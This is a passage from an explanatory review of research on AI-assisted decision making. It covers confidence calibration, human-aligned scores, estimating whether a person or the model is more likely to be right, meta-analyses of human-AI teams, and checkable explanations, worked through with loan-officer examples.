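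A second model was just as accurate but did not use the disguised features. With highlights, it reduced errors by 5.31 points, less than its average of 5.96 across all three displays. The highlights therefore seem to help only when the model uses information that people can't, an advantage that the researchers had built into the task. The highlights show people when to defer to a model, but not when to doubt it. The experiment also measured how much people improved on their first guesses, not whether they did better than the model.

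People can also fail to use good information. The same paper reanalyses a study of deepfake videos in which the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available value, but the final decisions of people who had seen those predictions contained about 30%.

### Confidence that fits the person's own

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that for some data, no rational person can make the best decisions using the AI's confidence score, even if it is perfectly calibrated. They assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to act when the AI's confidence or their own rises.

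An invented set of 200 applicants shows how this happens. Some have just told the officer they lost their jobs, but the model still counts their old salaries. Others have a short credit history that worries the officer, but the model has already taken it into account.

| Model's confidence in repayment | Officer's own view | Applicants | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | confident | 80 | 72 (90%) |
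| 0.8 | doubtful (lost job) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| 0.6 | confident | 50 | 32 (64%) |
| 0.6 | doubtful (short history) | 50 | 28 (56%) |

The model is calibrated, since 80 of the 100 applicants it scored at 0.8 repaid, as did 60 of the 100 it scored at 0.6. If a right decision means lending to those who repay and refusing those who don't, the best policy is to refuse only the 20 applicants in the second row, which is right 72% of the time. But an officer who followed this policy would refuse doubtful applicants at 0.8 and accept equally doubtful ones at 0.6. The definition above rules this out for a rational officer, whose best policy is to lend to everyone, which is right 70% of the time.

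Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score human-aligned if the chance of the outcome never falls as the model's or the person's confidence rises. Calibrating the score separately for each level of the person's confidence is one way to achieve this. A doubtful officer would then see 0.40 for the lost jobs and 0.56 for the short histories, and could lend when the score is above 0.5. However, the officer has to record a view before seeing the score, and the bank needs enough past cases at each level of confidence. The adjusted score also includes the officer's view, so in this example the bank could apply the cut-off automatically.

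The evidence that alignment improves decisions is modest. In data from 471 people on four tasks, people with AI advice outperformed the AI only at recognising cities in photographs, the task with the best alignment. But how far they fell short on the other tasks was not closely related to alignment. They nearly matched the AI at predicting census incomes, where alignment was worst, with an AUC of 0.799 against the AI's 0.800. The gap was larger for dating paintings (0.820 against 0.867), even though alignment was much better.

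Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and could revise the guess after seeing a calibrated AI's confidence. The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence aligned with the players' own by skewing which cards players saw. When their first guess was not the best one, players in the better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often. These groups had seen different cards, though, so alignment may not be the only cause. In a comparison that avoided this problem, the researchers kept the cards the same and recalibrated the AI's confidence to fit the players'. Final guesses improved by about two points.

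### Estimating who is more likely to be right

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, compare the AI's chance of being right with the person's. They did not ask people how confident they were, because in a small preliminary study stated confidence was unrelated to accuracy. They estimated each person's chance from earlier decisions on the census income task:

1. The person judges 20 cases without help.
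2. The system fits simple rules to these decisions, such as "over 40 and married means a high income", and the person corrects them.
3. For a new case, the system finds the ten most similar cases with known outcomes and uses the rules to predict how the person would have judged each one.
4. It averages the results, giving more weight to closer cases and treating distant ones as nearly a coin flip.

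A case at distance *d* has a weight of w = 2 / (2 + d). It adds w + (1 − w)/2 to the total if the person would have been right on it, and (1 − w)/2 if not. If all ten cases are at a distance of 2 and the person would have been right on eight, the person's estimated chance of being right is (8 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.65. By this estimate, the person is more likely to be right than an AI with a confidence of 0.60, but less likely than one with a confidence of 0.70.

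The main experiment had 289 valid participants and an AI that was right on 14 of 20 cases. One group saw both estimates. A second group had to decide before seeing the AI's answer whenever the person's estimate was higher than the AI's. In those cases, a third group saw only an explanation, not the AI's answer.

| Group | Accuracy | p, compared with AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% | |
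| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% | |
| Both estimates shown | 75.8% | .078 |
| Person decides first when stronger | 76.7% | .027 |
| AI's answer withheld when the person is stronger | 75.4% | .078 |

The best design led to about one more correct decision in 20, mostly because people followed fewer of the model's wrong answers. Ma and colleagues did not test a group that had to decide first in randomly chosen cases, so part of the gain may come from making people think for themselves rather than from knowing whether they or the model was stronger.

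### What the meta-analyses find

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, 171 of which also measured the AI alone. AI agents found its papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Effects are in standard deviations of performance, with positive numbers meaning that the combination did better.

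| People with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually perform better with AI help, but on average they do worse with it than the better of the two would alone. In the 2024 analysis, the effect in the second row was +0.46 when people were stronger than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was stronger. Cabrera and colleagues' experiment shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. On fake reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

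Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis. But that analysis averaged over every kind of explanation, so it is weak evidence about explanations designed to show reliability. The 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone (p = .002), but this could be because explanations make people follow a stronger AI more often. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the link as a hypothesis to test in future experiments.

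Feedback may matter too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies in the 2024 analysis. When participants had explanations, the human–AI combination tended to beat both the person and the AI alone if participants also learned the outcomes, and to do worse than the better of the two if they did not. This does not establish that the explanations helped. Bansal and colleagues' participants had feedback and outperformed both the person and the AI alone, but they did just as well without explanations. Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback after each decision, and about 30% of participants outperformed the AI whether they saw only its predictions or neutral explanations as well.

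### Explanations that people can check

According to Guo and colleagues, Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that an explanation can improve people's decisions only if it lets them verify the AI's recommendation. This is a different goal from calibrating trust. Suppose a model reports that a contract allows early repayment and quotes the clause. Someone can read the clause and settle the question without knowing how reliable the model is.

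Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without revealing the right answer. A note that the model is often wrong about seasonal workers doesn't verify anything about a particular applicant, but it may prompt the officer to use information the model lacks, such as next season's contract. The objection is sound, but it shows only that explanations can help in ways other than verification, not that verification is a poor target.

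Helping users check a model's answer is a better goal than calibrating their trust when the answer is much quicker to confirm than to work out. Checking also works when the model is confidently wrong or the case is unfamiliar, where estimates of reliability tend to fail. It works badly for predictions about the future. A loan officer can check an applicant's income against a payslip, but this does not show that the applicant will repay.

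Checking an explanation helps only if the check can expose a wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues' explanations for the law questions were short logical arguments, which readers could in principle have checked. But a researcher had written the arguments for wrong options in the same style as those for right ones, and people who read the explanations did no better than people who saw only the AI's confidence.

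Checking takes time, so an estimate of reliability is still useful for deciding where to check. A check is worthwhile if

chance of an error × share of errors that the check catches × cost of an error > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs £300 and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs £5,000. In the group where the model is right 95% of the time, a check prevents £200 of losses on average, which is less than it costs. In the group where the model is right 55% of the time, a check prevents £1,800 of losses on average, so it is worth making.

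### Choosing what to show

Before choosing a display, the bank should measure how well its officers decide without the model on the cases where the model is weak. If they do no better than the model and cannot refuse, postpone or investigate those cases, no display will help much, and the money is better spent improving the model.

If they do have a better option, a calibrated confidence score is the sensible default. It takes little work to provide, and none of Bansal and colleagues' explanations improved on it. An explanation that tracks reliability is worth the extra work when the source of the doubt affects what the officer should do next, such as when the model lacks a document the officer can request. The bank should prefer a checkable explanation wherever the evidence is at hand and checking costs less than the errors it would prevent.

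Abstention, where the model gives no prediction, suits groups of cases in which people are clearly better than the model but tend to follow it anyway. In the two-group example, abstaining on the second group guarantees Officer B 82.5% accuracy without having to interpret a score, but it reduces Officer A's accuracy to 72.5%. It also deprives people of good advice. When Ma and colleagues' system withheld a correct answer, people did worse than in the two designs that showed it.
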